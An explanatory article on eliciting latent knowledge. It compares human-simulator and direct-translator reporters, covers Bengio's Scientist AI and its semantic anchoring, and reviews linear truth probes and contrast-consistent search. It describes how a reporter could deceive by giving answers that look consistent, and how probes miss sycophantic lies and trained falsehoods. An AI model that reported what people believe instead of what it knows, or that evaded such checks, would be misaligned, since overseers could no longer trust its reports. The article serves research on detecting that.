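| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | No | Yes | None |

The human simulator and the direct translator have identical loss in training when the labels are all correct, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 cases, the simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels and the translator only 995, so training favors the simulator.

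Christiano and colleagues then look for a conceivable case in which each possible repair would fail. One repair is to have a person plan the tampering and label the result, because that person knows what happened. In the factory, an engineer could jam some gauges on purpose and label the machines by their actual state. A model that predicts an ordinary mechanic's verdict would then make errors in training. But a model that predicts the verdict of a mechanic who checks for every known way of jamming a gauge would make none, and it would still fail if a gauge jammed in a way nobody understands.

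Another repair is to penalize complicated reporters, which favors honest translation only if the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. The direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, but the dictionary gets longer as those concepts get further from ours. Suppose the human simulator takes a million bits to describe. The dictionary might take 200,000 bits if the predictor represents the room as a few solid objects, but 5 million if it represents the room as atoms, in which case the penalty favors the human simulator.

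People could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. Given two nearly identical plans, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering, a human simulator would report only the obvious tampering, and that inconsistency would look suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give whatever answers look consistent to the people checking. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy like this always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They say their argument is far from conclusive.

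*ELK prize results* raises a similar objection to a proposal that rewards a reporter for giving answers that depend on the predictor's internal state. The reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that fit what a person could see. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without revealing what the state represents.

These counterexamples show that the repairs aren't guaranteed to work. They don't show that a real network would become a human simulator, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails in any plausible case, however unlikely. The researchers accept that simple training might work in practice. Christiano put the chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

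### Separate wordings for facts and claims

Scientist AI's designers try to avoid the problem by controlling how statements are worded in the training data. As Bengio explained in his 2025 talk, the user of such a system can ask about the compound itself, with "Compound C is toxic", or about what people would write, with "Someone would write that compound C is toxic". The second form yields a prediction much like those of an ordinary language model.

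Outside science and mathematics, most training records would be of the first kind, so the Predictor might get little practice with the second. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to include "C is toxic" among the hidden statements that might explain somebody's claim that C is toxic. The Predictor has to give that statement a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the statement helps to explain the records. The Explainer can also include other explanations, such as the writer's motives.

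This ensures that the model has a variable named "C is toxic", but the variable could still have the wrong meaning. Reaching the minimum of the training objective doesn't guarantee the right meaning either, because that minimum is a posterior over variables that have sentences as names, and Bayes' rule doesn't connect a name to its ordinary meaning.

Bengio and colleagues use compression to argue that the model's sentence refers to the intended hidden fact. The same words name the hidden fact and the content of what people claim. The fact also has to fit with paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims from many authors and periods. They argue that one shared meaning gives the shortest description of all this, and that a different meaning would take extra description and fit the related evidence less well. They call this semantic anchoring.

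The argument is strong against arbitrary meanings. Suppose the model's version of "C is toxic" had a hidden exception for questions from a guardrail, and the exception took 20 bits to describe. Under a prior where probability halves with each extra bit of description, the odds against this version would start at about a million to 1, and nothing in the records would reduce them.

The compression argument is weaker against alternative meanings that also help compress the records. Bengio and colleagues point out that states of the world cause people's beliefs, which in turn cause what people write. A good causal model of the records would therefore contain both compound C's toxicity and what experts believe about it. Compression is a reason to include both variables, but it doesn't obviously determine which one "C is toxic" refers to.

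Direct measurements help because the factual sentence has to match a laboratory result even when the result contradicts what everyone had written. Reporters trained only on human judgments don't get this correction. But "what a careful scientist with these instruments would conclude" also matches the result, and it differs from the truth only where the instruments or the scientist would be wrong. Christiano and colleagues' objection to penalizing complexity also applies, because a fact that is awkward to express in the model's concepts could take longer to describe than a person's belief about it.

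Bengio and colleagues present all this as premises that researchers need to test. One premise is that a Predictor with enough data and computation will have semantic coverage, meaning that it won't confidently exclude the intended reading of a sentence unless the data rule that reading out. In the earlier injury-log example, the probability of harm was 0.40 if "harm" meant an injury and 0.05 if it meant an entry in the log. A Predictor evenly split between the readings would report about 0.23, which might be enough to block the action, while one that gave all its probability to the log-entry reading would report 0.05.

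When asked after his talk which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the hidden variables might drift. He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out. Bengio and colleagues also say that their design only partly mitigates the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the network could contain beliefs that it can't express as sentences.

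They argue that their safety result doesn't need a full solution, because a dangerous Predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, which should be rare. A misunderstanding of the word "harm" seems harder for this argument to handle than random error, because one wrong meaning could push the answers to thousands of questions in the same direction.

### Testing what a sentence means

Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests of meaning. The factory examples below are simple versions of them.

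| Test | Example | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fact and claim | "The alarm is harmless" and "The manual says that the alarm is harmless" | The model treats whatever the manual says as true |
| Paraphrase and translation | "The bearing is cracked", "There is a crack in the bearing", and the same sentence in French | The meaning depends on the wording |
| Entailment | "The bearing is cracked" can't be more probable than "The bearing is damaged" | The model doesn't connect related facts |
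| Contradiction | The probabilities of "The bearing is cracked" and "The bearing is not cracked" must add up to 1 | The model judges each sentence in isolation |

Two other proposals are to ask factual questions in fields where the training data contain mostly claims, and to inspect the Explainer's hidden statements for consistency across contexts.

These tests could reveal many mistakes, and a model that fails them shouldn't be used in a guardrail. But a model could pass every test in the table by reporting the probability that a sensible, well-informed engineer would give. Such an engineer doesn't believe everything in the manual, so the model would separate facts from claims. The engineer's opinion doesn't depend on the language of the question, and if it is coherent, it also satisfies entailment and contradiction.

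Suppose the model can tell that a gauge is jammed from a pattern in the gauge's power supply that no engineer would notice. An engineer would trust the gauge and assign a probability of 0 to a crack, 0 to damage, and 1 to no crack. If the model reports those probabilities, it passes all the tests, even when its own calculations imply a substantial chance of a crack.

A meaning that is too narrow can also pass these checks. If "toxic" means "fatal within two days" to the model, then "poisonous" and the French word may have the same narrow meaning, and all the probabilities may agree. An examiner could detect this by asking about a compound that destroys the liver over several months, but would first have to think of delayed effects.

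Bengio suggested tests that compare the meanings of Scientist AI's variables with the meanings an ordinary language model would give them. These tests could reveal a meaning that no person would recognize. They would be much less useful for detecting a model that reports what people believe instead of the hidden fact, because an ordinary language model also learned the meanings of words from human writing.

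Questions are most informative when the intended meaning and a likely wrong one have different exact posteriors. The examiner could simulate machines with jammed gauges, give the model the power records, explain what they imply, and see whether it answers 0.31 or 0. Each test can rule out only the wrong meanings the examiner has thought of. Failures would still be very informative, and success on forms of deception held back from training would be better evidence than success on familiar ones.

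### Looking for truth inside the network

Researchers have also tried to bypass the model's answers and read its activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a sentence. The usual tool is a linear probe. If h is the list of activations at one layer, after subtracting their average, the probe calculates

p(true) = σ(w · h),

where σ converts any number into a probability and w is a list of weights learned from examples. The weights define a "truth direction" among the activations. Like a reporter, a probe could learn something that merely coincides with truth in its training examples.

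In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find such a direction without labels, called contrast-consistent search. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe how it works. The researcher ends each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and the probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes

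[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The loss is zero only if one version gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0. Truth meets this condition because exactly one of the two answers is correct. The method gave better results on ten varied language datasets than asking the model directly, which suggested that the activations contained usable information about truth.

But the loss is also zero for any other feature that exactly one version of each pair has. If the prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is yes, "agrees with Alice" separates the pairs perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could pick up a character's opinion instead of the correct answer. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Canavan and colleagues choose the end that gives the better test score, which requires labels that a user wouldn't have for unanswerable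 questions.

Mallen and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to answer truthfully in some contexts and falsely in others. According to the summary in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the correct answer and the model's output are always the same in the truthful contexts, so a probe trained only on those contexts could be tracking either one. In the untruthful contexts, probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's false output.

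The information remained inside the model while it was giving false answers, which is encouraging for people who want to use probes. Probes trained with correct labels in the untruthful contexts worked nearly as well as those trained in the truthful ones. But identifying the trustworthy layers required correct labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also cites evidence that training a model with rewards for deception can make probes less reliable, and it cites two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, who doubt that existing probes measure what a model believes at all.

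### From easy statements to hard ones

More recent experiments test whether a probe trained on easy statements works on harder ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports one favorable result, using Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than probes trained on 70% of the MMLU questions themselves. This suggests that the probes learned more than the quirks of simple statements.

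*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) made the tasks harder in controlled steps. The factual tasks start with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then add negation, then pairs of facts, then counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The arithmetic tasks use one, two or three operations. The study tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes at every layer.

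They measured the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement higher than every true one. The table gives results from layer 25 of 32 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step arithmetic | City facts, negations and pairs of facts | 0.96 |
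| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 |

The 0.96 is impressive because sums and city facts look so different on the surface. It rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked the model whether the statement was correct. But probes mostly failed when a statement required the model to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues argue that the 0.57 can't be due to the model lacking the ability, because a probe trained on the five-city task itself reaches 0.82.

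The choice of layer also made a large difference. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on city facts separated true from false almost perfectly, yet scored close to 0 on the negated statements. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would produce this result, since "Paris is not in France" is false even though the city and country match. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Tests on positive statements alone would have given no reason to prefer those layers.

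Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that harder statements were also longer, that the models might encode truth in a form no linear probe can detect, and that larger models might behave differently. They didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often a probe missed a truth value that the model had computed.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests probes on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, and those trained on any one of five basic types also worked well on the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, or lies in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on the reversed setting scored about 0.28 on the basic types, so it ranked false statements above true ones most of the time.

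When the researchers trained a probe on all the kinds of lie together, it did well on every one. This supports the view that the model has a general truth direction that narrow training sets fail to find. But finding it took labeled examples of every kind of lie in the test. A user facing an unfamiliar kind would have neither the labels nor a way to tell whether the probe had failed. The direction for sycophantic lies was also closer to the others before the model's final training as a chat assistant, so a probe may need to be rechecked after each round of training.

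Canavan and colleagues tested such methods under conditions resembling those in which people would need them. They compared unsupervised methods, probes trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and combinations of the two. In one test, each school math problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, politicians' statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted these statements by political leaning when the task was to judge accuracy.

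Two other tests are directly relevant to guardrails. Harmful actions are rare, so the researchers trained some methods on computer commands of which 99% or even 100% were safe, then tested whether they could pick out malicious ones. They also mixed math solutions with political value judgments. A good method should give the value judgments scores in the middle instead of confident answers. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges (distracting features, unbalanced training data and questions without a definite answer), and combining methods helped only partly.

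These results don't directly test Scientist AI, because its designers don't plan to start from a pretrained language model. But Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning such a model with their objective could provide evidence about the approach. Researchers could then run the same tests on the fine-tuned model, asking in the factual form whether a solution is correct while a character in the prompt insists it is wrong.
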